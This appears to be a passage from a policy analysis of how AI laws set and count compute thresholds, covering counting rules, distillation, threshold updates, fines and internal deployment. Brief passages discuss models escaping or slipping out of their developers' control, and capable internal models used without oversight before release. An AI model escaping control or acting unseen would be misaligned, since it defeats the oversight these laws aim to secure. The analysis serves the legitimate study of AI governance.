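The results for the five hypothetical companies rest on the assumption that each one could state its training compute as a single figure. In practice, a developer can reach very different totals for the same model, depending on which operations it counts and how it measures them. A law that sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP without a counting rule leaves companies to decide part of the test for whether it covers them.

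### One model, two totals

Suppose Elm, a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue, trains its first large model. The table shows its compute in units of 10^25 FLOP. The narrow rule adds up the main training run and later training of the same model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* calls this the standard approach. The broad rule counts every operation Elm performed to produce the model.

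| Use of compute | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | 0 | 2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Building the reward model that scores the answers | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0 | 1.5 |
| A version that Elm trained and abandoned | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 12.5 |

The total is 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP under the narrow rule, which would leave Elm with no duties in California, and 1.25 × 10^26 under the broad one, which would give it the full set. SB 53's rule covers initial training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law* notes. This means the first and third rows count, but the rule doesn't explicitly address the other four. The EU's rule falls between the narrow and broad rules because it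 counts private synthetic data but leaves out reward models and failed experiments.

Developers often delete intermediate results during training and calculate them again later because storing them takes too much memory. If Elm repeats every forward pass, it adds two operations per weight and token to the usual six, or a third more. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading laboratories founded, seems right to recommend leaving these operations out of the count, because they don't make the model more capable.

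The Forum would also leave out abandoned versions, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. This argument is less convincing. If Elm trains ten versions with reinforcement learning and keeps the best, it has used all ten runs to get a better model, but the count includes only a tenth of the compute it used at that stage. The EU counts discarded samples of synthetic data, which is a similar case.

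Counting every experiment would go too far the other way. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The figures were 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. These figures measure spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the gap in FLOP is probably smaller. Much of the research also serves several models, so a law that counted it would do better to measure the company's spending than to assign the experiments to one model.

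Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. For phi-4, a Microsoft model, it took about a quarter as much compute as the pre-training budget, although Epoch AI calls that an extreme case. Synthetic data is also getting harder to define. Kimi K2's developers used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and it is unclear whether a rule about synthetic data would cover the compute used to generate them.

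Reinforcement learning is easier to classify, but simply adding its compute to the total understates its effect on capability. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10 per cent more compute to train than GPT-4o, the model it was likely based on. Scores on a set of hard science questions rose from 48 to 77 per cent, partly because o1 spent longer on each answer. Epoch AI thinks the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if used for more pre-training. A drafter could in principle give reinforcement learning a higher weight in the total, but nobody yet understands how its compute relates to capability well enough to choose the weight.

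The law also needs a rule for merged models. The Forum would treat separately trained models as one, and add up all their compute, if the developer combines them and trains the result further. If Elm did this with two models of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would exceed 1.2 × 10^26. If it kept them separate and sent each question to whichever model was better at it, each would count alone and neither would reach 10^26. Counting them separately makes sense for a chatbot and its safety filter, the Forum's example, but it also gives developers a reason to build powerful systems from parts they never train together.

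### Formula or chip-hours

*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways of estimating training compute. One is based on the model, as in the Commission's formula, which multiplies six by the number of weights and the number of training tokens. The other is based on the hardware, using the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

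The Forum accepts both the formula and the hardware method, which multiplies chip-days by each chip's peak speed. Denain and Wu assumed that chips achieve only 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pre-training and less in reinforcement learning. At 30 per cent, a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula comes out at 2 × 10^26 by the hardware method, so the choice of method can decide whether a run crosses the American threshold. The Forum suggests using the hardware method mainly for a first check. This works well because a company whose run stays below the threshold even at peak speed needs no further calculation. A statute would still have to say that the formula, or a measured rate of use, decides the remaining cases.

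Two of the Forum's other principles would limit what developers have to count and report. Developers could ignore minor operations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent, a tighter margin than the EU's 30 per cent. They would also report only the best of several versions of a model in any six months. "Best" would usually mean the version with the highest benchmark scores or the one the developer judges best, but the most dangerous version might be another one, such as a weaker model with extra training in biology. Developers could choose to report such versions too, but the Forum would not require it.

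### Borrowed weights and distilled models

A company can also build on a model that somebody else paid to train. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, built its Thomson models on Alibaba's openly available Qwen models. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the larger model's final training run at under $450,000, out of about $40 million for the whole project. That model scored above GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 on the paper's average of benchmarks, which leaned towards legal work. At the price used in the last section, $450,000 buys about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half a per cent of the American threshold.

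Whether Qwen's own training compute counts is disputed. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks SB 53 seems to include it, because the total covers pre-training as well as fine-tuning. But the law refers to the compute that "the person has used", which suggests it doesn't count. If it does, Thomson Reuters would need a figure from Alibaba, which Curl says did not disclose Qwen's training compute, and regulators would lack the figure too. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service. If Qwen's compute doesn't count, companies can release models close to the frontier with no duties under SB 53. Curl proposes counting the combined compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business.

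Distillation opens a wider gap, because the smaller model need not contain any of the larger one's weights. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. At the same ratio, a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a student trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the EU's upper threshold and the American one. Modern models may not distil as efficiently, but developers still have an incentive to use distillation to stay below the thresholds.

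When one model (the student) is distilled from another (the teacher), a drafter could count three amounts of compute: training the student, running the teacher to produce examples, and training the teacher. Most rules count only the first. The EU adds the second if the examples stay private. The specialist article *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reported that a distilled model's total includes the original's compute, but the Commission's list of exclusions contradicts this.

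Curl suggests that California may need to count the compute used to train the teacher model, but the student's developer often doesn't know that figure. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, according to Denain and Wu. To count Claude's training compute, California would have to get the figure from Anthropic, then decide how many exchanges make one model another's teacher. With no minimum, any model trained on web pages that contain some chatbot text might count as a student.

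A narrower rule would count the teacher's compute only when the same company, including its affiliates, trained both models. That company has the figure and is the one that could otherwise avoid a threshold on purpose. New York's dropped clause had roughly this effect. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, reports that an Arizona bill, HB 4098, has the same combination of compute, cost and distillation tests. Neither approach would cover a competitor that copies a model without permission.

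### Who can check a developer's figure

Officials who want to check a developer's reported compute could start with cloud billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these as usable now because providers already record the type of chip and the hours used, but they do not cover a company's own data centres or give a total for work spread over several providers. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to hide their training.

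Chips could also count their own operations and report the total securely. The paper cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so a law drafted now can't rely on them.

Billing records also show only how long Elm's chips ran, not whether a given hour went into the final model, a repeated calculation or an abandoned version. An outsider who converts Elm's chip-hours into FLOP will get close to the broad total of 1.25 × 10^26, but only someone with Elm's training logs can calculate the narrow rule's total of 7.5 × 10^25. A narrow rule may follow capability more closely, but an inspector needs access to the company's internal records to apply it. Illinois's yearly auditor would have that access, but only at companies that already count as large frontier developers, so a company that wrongly concludes it is below the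 threshold would never hire one.

A simple remedy would be to require a short record from any company whose chip-hours, counted at peak speed, put it over the threshold. The company would state its compute total, its method and what it left out. This would take little work and give officials a list of the close cases.

### Growth in compute and in the number of models

A compute threshold becomes dated even if training compute is counted accurately. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page updated in November. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

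Algorithms also improve, by about 2.5-fold a year on the estimate cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. If that rate has held since October 2023, when Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26, a developer can now match a 10^26 model of that time with roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The figure is rough, and Magic's result suggests that a small laboratory can sometimes do far better. A fixed threshold therefore soon becomes too low to single out the leading developers and too high to catch models as capable as those it was meant to cover. The EU faces this dilemma over its 10^25 threshold.

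Outside counts of the models above the thresholds are uncertain. Epoch AI had high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33 models on its 2025 list, and it could not rule out that another 22 models it left off also belonged on it.

The projection that Crowell & Moring cited in its account of Illinois's law comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The paper first projected the size of each year's largest training run from investment in the biggest cluster, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models' training compute would be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010, and drew a growing number of models from that distribution.

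| Scenario | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment stalls | 10 | 61 |
| Trends continue | 30 | 235 |
| AI investment booms | 80 | 528 |

The forecast includes only models that Epoch AI considers notable, and it counts a model and its later versions, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, as one. A regulator who counted each release separately would find more models. But the forecast was for about ten models above 10^26 by 2026, and the count in May 2026 was three. Developers may be disclosing less, or getting more out of smaller training runs, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5.

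Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They also modelled how releases are distributed over training compute and relied mainly on Epoch AI's database, so the two forecasts are not independent. Both predict that the number of models above the threshold will grow, which would require either a regulator that can handle hundreds of models or a threshold that rises.

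### Compute spent after training

A model's ability also depends on how much compute it uses when it runs. It can reason at length before it answers, or attempt a problem a thousand times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* argues that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts. Tools also increase a model's ability. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, makes the underlying model a much better programmer with no further training by giving it access to files and other software.

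Adding this compute to the training total would not help. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a very long task of ten million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 operations. That is a tiny fraction of 10^26, even if it lets the model succeed at a cyberattack it would otherwise fail. The model would need to run 50 million such tasks to reach 10^26, so the total would measure how much the model is used rather than how dangerous it is.

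FLOP are a poor measure of the capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of an Epoch AI estimate, reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold worldwide in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises a report which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than it has for any other transformative technology. A model that was too expensive to use for an attack at release may be cheap enough two years later, even though its weights and training compute have not changed.

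Arnold and Bernardo point out that when models use the same amount of compute to run, those with more training compute still tend to do better. This is a good argument for training thresholds, because it partly preserves the ranking of models and so lets a threshold still pick out the strongest. But a threshold of 10^26 cannot guarantee that models below it are safe, because their capabilities keep changing after the developer has finished counting training compute.

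### Seven ways to change the threshold

The laws and proposals described so far deal with an outdated figure in six ways, and researchers have tested a seventh, which sets the threshold relative to the largest model. The table shows how each handles the two possible errors.

| Method | Example | If harmless models cross the threshold | If dangerous models stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed figure | New York's June 2025 bill | Needs a new law | Needs a new law |
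| Inflation adjustment | SB 1047's cost conditions | Figure rises a little | Makes the problem slightly worse |
| Agency rule in either direction | SB 1047's compute thresholds; the EU | Agency can raise it | Agency can lower it |
| Upward-only agency rule | FRONTIER Act | Agency can raise it | Needs a new law |
| Threshold relative to the largest model | Kumar and Manning's test | Rises automatically | Moves further away from them |
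| Yearly advice to the legislature | California, New York, Illinois | Needs a new law, with advice | Needs a new law, with advice |
| Expiry date | The June draft of the federal bill | Duties end unless renewed | Duties end unless renewed |

The falling price of compute would have loosened SB 1047's cost condition, even with its inflation adjustment. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, and rental prices follow, an inflation-adjusted $100 million will buy about seven times as much compute after five years.

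A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models steady, which suits a small regulator. A threshold of a tenth of the largest known run would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the American figure. If the largest run grew fivefold in a year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and developers would no longer have duties for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, though it would be no safer than before. One company could also change its rivals' obligations, since announcing a run ten times larger than any before could put most of them out of scope that day. A legislature could reduce both problems by fixing each year's threshold in advance, based on the largest run reported the year before, and by keeping duties in place for models already covered.

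If officials can only raise the threshold, they cannot lower one that is too high to cover capable models, a problem that efficient training and distillation are already making likely. An expiry date forces legislators to revisit the law, but they have to renew every duty to keep any of them. A deadlocked legislature would end the law for the largest developers as well as for those it no longer needed to cover.

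Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes SB 53 as "designed to evolve", but the Department of Technology can only advise. If the Department recommends a figure on 1 January 2027 and the legislature follows the same calendar as for SB 53, a new threshold would take effect in January 2028. At the recent rate, the largest training run would grow fivefold during that year.

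### Delegating the power or keeping it

That delay is the main argument for letting an agency change the figure. Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because a law that cannot be updated will by default stop covering what its drafters had in mind. An agency can also see the notices and incident reports that companies file, and it can consider a single technical question without reopening the rest of the law. When a legislature amends a scope test, every other clause is open to bargaining, as the September 2025 changes to SB 53 showed.

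The argument against letting an agency change the threshold freely is that the threshold decides who is regulated, which is a political choice. The agency might bring in thousands of companies that legislators never discussed, or quietly exempt the ones that lobbied hardest. Arnold and Bernardo worry about sudden changes that disrupt companies' plans, an agency that extends its own reach, and an agency that lacks the expertise to choose well. The third worry is serious for a state, since few officials have measured a training run.

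An agency with the power to change a threshold may not use it. The European Commission, for example, has left its threshold at 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act contains no formula for adjusting the figure, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically.

Legislators can address most of the worries about the power to change the threshold by limiting that power. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a clause stating the law's purpose, for example that updates may cover only the most advanced models in some field or those that materially increase a named risk. They also suggest fixed review dates, listed criteria, public comment and money for expert staff. They would exempt individual models from some duties, for instance after months of use without contributing to the risk in question. This would deal with harmless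 models without changing the threshold for everyone.

A drafter could go further and let the agency set the threshold within a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, with six months' notice of any change. Companies could then plan for the worst case, and legislators would still set the outer limits. This seems better than a threshold fixed in the law or one left entirely to the agency, as long as the agency can both raise and lower the threshold.

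Officials who write the counting rule can change the law's scope even if the statute fixes the threshold. The choice of rule can raise Elm's total by two-thirds, from 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. A legislature that wants to control the scope has to put the main counting choices in the law, beginning with discarded versions, synthetic data and distillation, or place the same limits on the agency's changes to the counting rule as on its changes to the threshold.

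## How the effect of one parameter depends on the others

Elm's two totals show that a drafter can change a law's scope without changing its threshold. Other parameters interact in similar ways, so adjusting one alone may have no effect, or a large effect on another clause.

### The condition that decides

When a scope test joins its conditions with "and", only the conditions that a company fails keep it outside the law. A company fails a condition when its figure divided by the matching threshold is 1 or less. The law covers the company if every ratio exceeds 1, whereas a test that uses "or" requires only one ratio above 1.

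Anthropic's June framework uses both words, so its test is:

min( compute ÷ 10^25 FLOP, max( AI revenue ÷ $500 million, AI research spending ÷ $1 billion ) ) > 1

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $100 million a year from AI and spends $900 million a year on AI research. These figures are 20, 0.2 and 0.9 times their respective thresholds. The laboratory falls outside the framework because neither its revenue nor its spending reaches the threshold. Lawmakers could cut the revenue threshold to $150 million, or the compute threshold to any lower figure, and the laboratory would still have no duties. Cutting the spending threshold to $800 million would bring it in.

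In Michigan's H.B. 4668, the effect of lowering one spending threshold depends on the other. According to CSIS, the bill would apply to developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on compute for all their models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the sponsors had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, a model that reportedly cost $6 million. A developer that spent $6 million on such a model and $60 million on all its models over the year would fall outside the bill, even if the $5 million threshold were lowered to $1 million. That change would only add small models from companies that already exceed the $100 million threshold. To cover low-budget newcomers, legislators would have to lower the $100 million threshold.

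The revenue threshold in the three state laws currently has little effect. In the May 2026 count, only xAI and OpenAI had models above 10^26 FLOP, and CSIS expects both to exceed the $500 million revenue threshold. Lowering it to $100 million would not have added any developer on that list. The revenue threshold will start to matter when smaller companies cross the compute threshold.

### Staying just below a threshold

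A company that crosses the deciding threshold takes on the cost of a framework, an auditor and regular filings all at once. Call this yearly cost C, and let m be the share of each extra dollar of revenue that the company keeps as profit. A company that could earn revenue R makes more money by stopping at the threshold T whenever

m × (R − T) < C, which is the same as R < T + C ÷ m.

Suppose C is $5 million and the company keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. C ÷ m is then $20 million, so a company that could take in between $500 million and $520 million does better by stopping at $500 million. That band is only 4 per cent of the threshold, and a fast-growing laboratory would pass through it within weeks.

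Delaying revenue costs a company less than giving it up. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company heading for $505 million could move a $10 million delivery from December to January and postpone its duties by a year. The FRONTIER Act uses a 36-month total that is recalculated every month, so the same delay would postpone the company's duties by about a month.

The band above a compute threshold is wider. At the price used for the hypothetical companies, 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million. If each extra dollar spent on compute earns a profit of 20 cents, a company would need to spend $25 million more on compute to recover the $5 million cost of coverage. It would therefore stop at 10^26 FLOP rather than train a model of up to 1.25 × 10^26. Developers also choose the size of a run in advance, but they can only forecast revenue.

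Both calculations assume that the threshold is the last one the company crosses. When a law joins its thresholds with "and", the company takes on the whole cost at that point. A Californian start-up with $40 million of revenue has little reason to stay below 10^26 FLOP, because the lower tier's duties are light. The retailer would take on every duty at once, so it has more reason to stay below, which it could easily do by buying access to another company's model.

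No one has yet measured this behaviour at an AI threshold, but economists have studied similar behaviour in France. Firms there with 50 or more employees must set up and fund works councils and send the government more detailed statistics, and they face more obstacles to laying people off, according to the American Economic Association's *Why so many French firms are stuck at 49 employees* (2016). Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They added the rules to a standard model in which better managers run larger firms, and estimated from the distribution of firm sizes that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss of welfare at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages were fully flexible.

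Some of those firms may not have stayed small. The Institut des politiques publiques' *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* reports that far more French firms declare 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) concluded that a significant share of companies deliberately under-report their staff, and they urge caution about studies that assume full compliance. If firms misreport instead of staying small, the rules do less economic damage than the model implies, but they also protect fewer workers.

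AI developers could respond in either way, depending on whether the threshold is based on revenue or compute. Accountants audit revenue, so a company that wants to report less of it mostly has to earn less or earn it later. But developers count their own compute, and choosing a favourable counting method is easier than training a smaller model. If they behave like the French firms, reported training runs will cluster just below 10^26 FLOP. Regulators could look for such a cluster only if companies below the threshold also had to report their compute.

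An American audit rule gave listed companies a similar incentive. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company needed an outside auditor's opinion on its financial controls once public investors held $75 million of its shares, so a company near that figure had a reason to buy back shares. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted most companies with less than $100 million in revenue. This removed the incentive for those companies, because the share figure no longer decided whether they needed the audit.

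### What the definition of harm leaves out

Lakeland's definition of harm left out a model's escape, so its testing, framework and reporting duties did not cover that risk. The words "single incident" in SB 53 have a similar effect. Suppose a model could help 40 unconnected people each kill two relatives with poison. Eighty people would die, but no single incident would come near the threshold of more than 50 deaths. A large developer would not have to address the danger in its framework or mention it in its transparency report. SB 53's ban on false statements also covers only catastrophic risk and, for large developers, compliance with their frameworks. A false claim that the model refuses requests for poisons would probably not break SB 53, though it might break a general consumer law.

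Changing the casualty figure usually affects testing less than changing the list of causes (weapons, unsupervised crime and escape), because the list determines which abilities a company has to look for. New York's drafters lowered the figure from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. A developer can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but not whether the pathogen would kill 60 people or 110. The figure matters mainly after a disaster, when somebody can count the victims.

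Anthropic's framework partly separates testing from reporting. Developers would test in four named areas, including automated research, and would report any theft of a covered model's weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. But they would have to report loss of control only if it caused death or injury, so OpenAI might again have had no duty to report the Hugging Face hack.

The FRONTIER Act separates reporting from emergency powers more fully by not making every reportable incident grounds for halting a model. This is sensible because a report takes a company a few hours, so the definition of a reportable incident can be broad. An order to withdraw a model could cost billions of dollars, so the grounds for it need to be narrower.

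### Audits and the cost of a precise promise

Because all three state laws allow a fine for breaking one's own framework, each precise promise adds to a company's expected fines:

expected fine = number of promises × chance of breaking each × chance of detection × fine

Suppose Alder's framework promises ten specific tests for each release, and staff have a 5 per cent chance of missing each one. If the state learns of one broken promise in ten, the expected fine is 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $50,000 per release. If an auditor finds nine in ten, the expected fine rises to $450,000. Birch promised to test "where appropriate", so its expected fine is zero in either case.

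With the audit, a precise framework leads to nine times as much in fines, while a vague one still leads to none. These sums are small for a company that earns $2 billion, but a published adverse finding could do it more harm. In Illinois, the lead auditor also has to sign the report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Alder can most easily avoid an adverse finding by promising less next year.

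A minimum standard changes this incentive. If the law requires the ten tests, Birch cannot avoid them through vague wording, and the auditor discourages it from skipping tests rather than from promising them. The US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act takes this approach, though it leaves a federal official to set the minimum.

Anthropic's framework instead recommends fines for failing to run required evaluations, publish a framework or report incidents. Companies would also certify each year that they had followed their frameworks, with penalties for material misrepresentation. Under these rules, a company that admitted breaking a promise would not be fined for the breach itself. Alder could then make precise promises with less risk of a fine, but it would also have less reason to keep them.

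### Deadlines and internal use

Companies often use a model themselves before they release it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal versions may have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. Some are "helpful-only" models, trained to comply with any request, and some can change a company's code or start training runs. But many legal deadlines start at release.

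Suppose Alder finishes training a model on 10 January 2028, and its staff start using it that day to write code and run experiments. Alder releases the model and publishes its California transparency report on 1 September, almost eight months later. If Alder never released the model, it would never have to publish one.

The quarterly summaries of internal risk fill part of this gap. Alder would normally send one to the Office of Emergency Services by the end of March. But SB 53 lets a company choose another reasonable schedule without the state's agreement, so Alder could move to yearly summaries, and the first might arrive after the release.

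Kwon and Casper point out two more weaknesses in the California and New York laws. Companies must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Each company also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. If Alder's engineers train the model a little further every day in February and connect it to new tools, no single change may look substantial, even though the March version could be far more capable than the January one.

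The EU has a similar gap. Kwon and Casper note that its Code of Practice requires a detailed report on a model only when the provider places it on the market. Until then, officials mainly see the provider's general safety framework, unless a serious incident occurs.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, has a different mismatch. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but the ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Officials would also have to know whom to ask, and a company could use a powerful model internally for years without giving them a reason to ask. New York partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to register, which gives officials a list of companies but not of their internal models.

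Two other deadlines in the FRONTIER Act conflict. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident through an official channel, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to create that channel. The reporting clause has no start date of its own, so a company whose weights were stolen in the first month might have to report the theft before the channel existed. The bill also sets the same deadline for the first framework and the first auditor, as Illinois does, so an auditor who started work that day would have no record of compliance to check.

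Anthropic proposes a public risk report at least every six months that covers any internal model substantially riskier than the ones the company serves to customers. The public would wait at most about six months to learn of such a model. A drafter could shorten the wait by starting a deadline at the first internal use outside the team that built the model, a date a company can easily record.

### One fine or 365

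The FRONTIER Act has the same $1 million maximum penalty as SB 53 but counts each day of a violation separately. The table shows the effect on a breach that lasts a year.

| Company's yearly revenue | $1 million once | $1 million a day for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 2.5% of revenue | 913% |
| $500 million | 0.2% | 73% |
| $2 billion | 0.05% | 18% |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | 1.8% |

The single fine is trivial for every company California can fine. The daily fine could bankrupt a start-up but is modest for the largest companies. Courts would rarely impose the maximum, but a company's lawyers have to consider it when deciding whether to settle.

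Daily counting also makes the maximum fine depend on how quickly somebody notices the breach. Suppose Alder misses the deadline for publishing a change to its framework. The maximum is $200 million if an auditor notices after 200 days, but about $30 million if officials check every month. A company that finds its own error on day 150 also has a reason to say nothing, because reporting it would expose the company to a $150 million claim.

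Expected fines are part of the cost C, so they affect how companies behave near a threshold. If daily counting adds $5 million a year to the expected cost of coverage, the band above the $500 million revenue threshold widens from $20 million to $40 million.

A cap based on revenue would solve much of this. If the cap were 3 per cent of yearly revenue, as in the EU, Alder's fine would stop growing after 60 days, at $60 million, and a start-up earning $40 million would owe at most $1.2 million. Anthropic also recommends fines that rise with global revenue and repeated violations, but gives no rate.

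### Whether a simpler law would be safer

Each extra parameter gives lawyers another term to dispute, so a drafter might reasonably respond to these interactions by writing a shorter law. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, partly supports this. It discusses rules that rely on an easily measured proxy and fail when the proxy stops matching the rule's purpose, and it recommends, among other things, using few proxies, stating the purpose in the text and reviewing the rule often. One of its examples, from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, is a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", although some people drive safely above it and others dangerously below it.

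The article's historical cases support simplicity less clearly. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home copying of digital music in great detail, but its definition of a digital musical recording left out files on a computer's hard drive. When the recording industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the act did not cover the device because it copied music from hard drives. A shorter act with the same definition would have failed too.

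The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 worded one of its bans too briefly. It barred countries from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed missiles that would leave orbit before completing a full circle. The United States and the Soviet Union closed this gap in 1979 by agreeing to a term that covered such missiles.

In a scope test, how a drafter joins the conditions matters more than how many there are. Suppose compute, revenue and spending thresholds each miss 10 per cent of dangerous developers and wrongly catch 10 per cent of harmless ones, with independent errors.

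| Scope test | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers caught |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | 10% | 10% |
| All three, as in the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any one of the three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Compute, and either revenue or spending, as in Anthropic's framework | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

In practice the errors overlap, because companies that spend heavily on AI also tend to train large models, so the real differences are smaller. Even so, Anthropic's combination misses about as many dangerous developers as a single condition does and catches far fewer harmless ones. Requiring any two of the three conditions reduces both errors, but none of the laws or proposals described here does so. A two-of-three rule would be harder to explain to legislators, and companies would have to track three figures.

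If a law used only a compute threshold, companies could still avoid it by stopping training just below the threshold, choosing a favourable counting rule or distilling a large model into a small one, and no second condition would catch them. A drafter can simplify the law by deleting conditions that never decide a case and keeping those that catch a different kind of error.

### Checks for a draft

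A drafter can find most of these problems with a spreadsheet and a calendar. The drafter needs to repeat the checks after each round of amendments, because legislators tend to change several parameters at once, as California's did in September 2025. The results for Lakeland, the imaginary state with eight parameters, show the kinds of problems these checks can find.

1. Invent a dozen companies and calculate their ratio for every condition in the scope test. Then halve and double each threshold. If a figure never changes a result, delete it or find out why somebody wanted it.
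2. Ask whether each company could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether an outsider could check. SB 53 gives its Department of Technology the same two questions. In Lakeland an outsider could look up the revenue of a listed company but would have to estimate the compute.
3. Estimate the yearly cost of coverage, divide it by a plausible profit margin, and count the companies within that distance above each threshold.
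4. Find every clause that uses each defined term, then narrow and widen the definition on paper. In Lakeland this exposes the missing words about escape.
5. Write the emptiest safety framework that a company's lawyer could defend. In Lakeland, "we test where appropriate" would probably pass, so the law needs a minimum standard or an auditor who can reject vague wording.
6. Follow one model through the calendar from the first day of training until its developer withdraws it, and mark when the authority and the public learn about it. Unless there is an incident, nobody in Lakeland hears anything before release, even if staff have used the model for a year.
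7. Calculate the maximum fine for the same late report after one day, 60 days and a year, for the smallest and the largest company that could owe it.
8. Apply the draft to things that have already happened, such as the Hugging Face hack, and to likely ones, such as a theft of weights that injures nobody. Write down which clause applies and what the company would have to do.
9. Move each figure as far as the update clause allows, then try to move it back. Lakeland's upward-only clause fails the second step.
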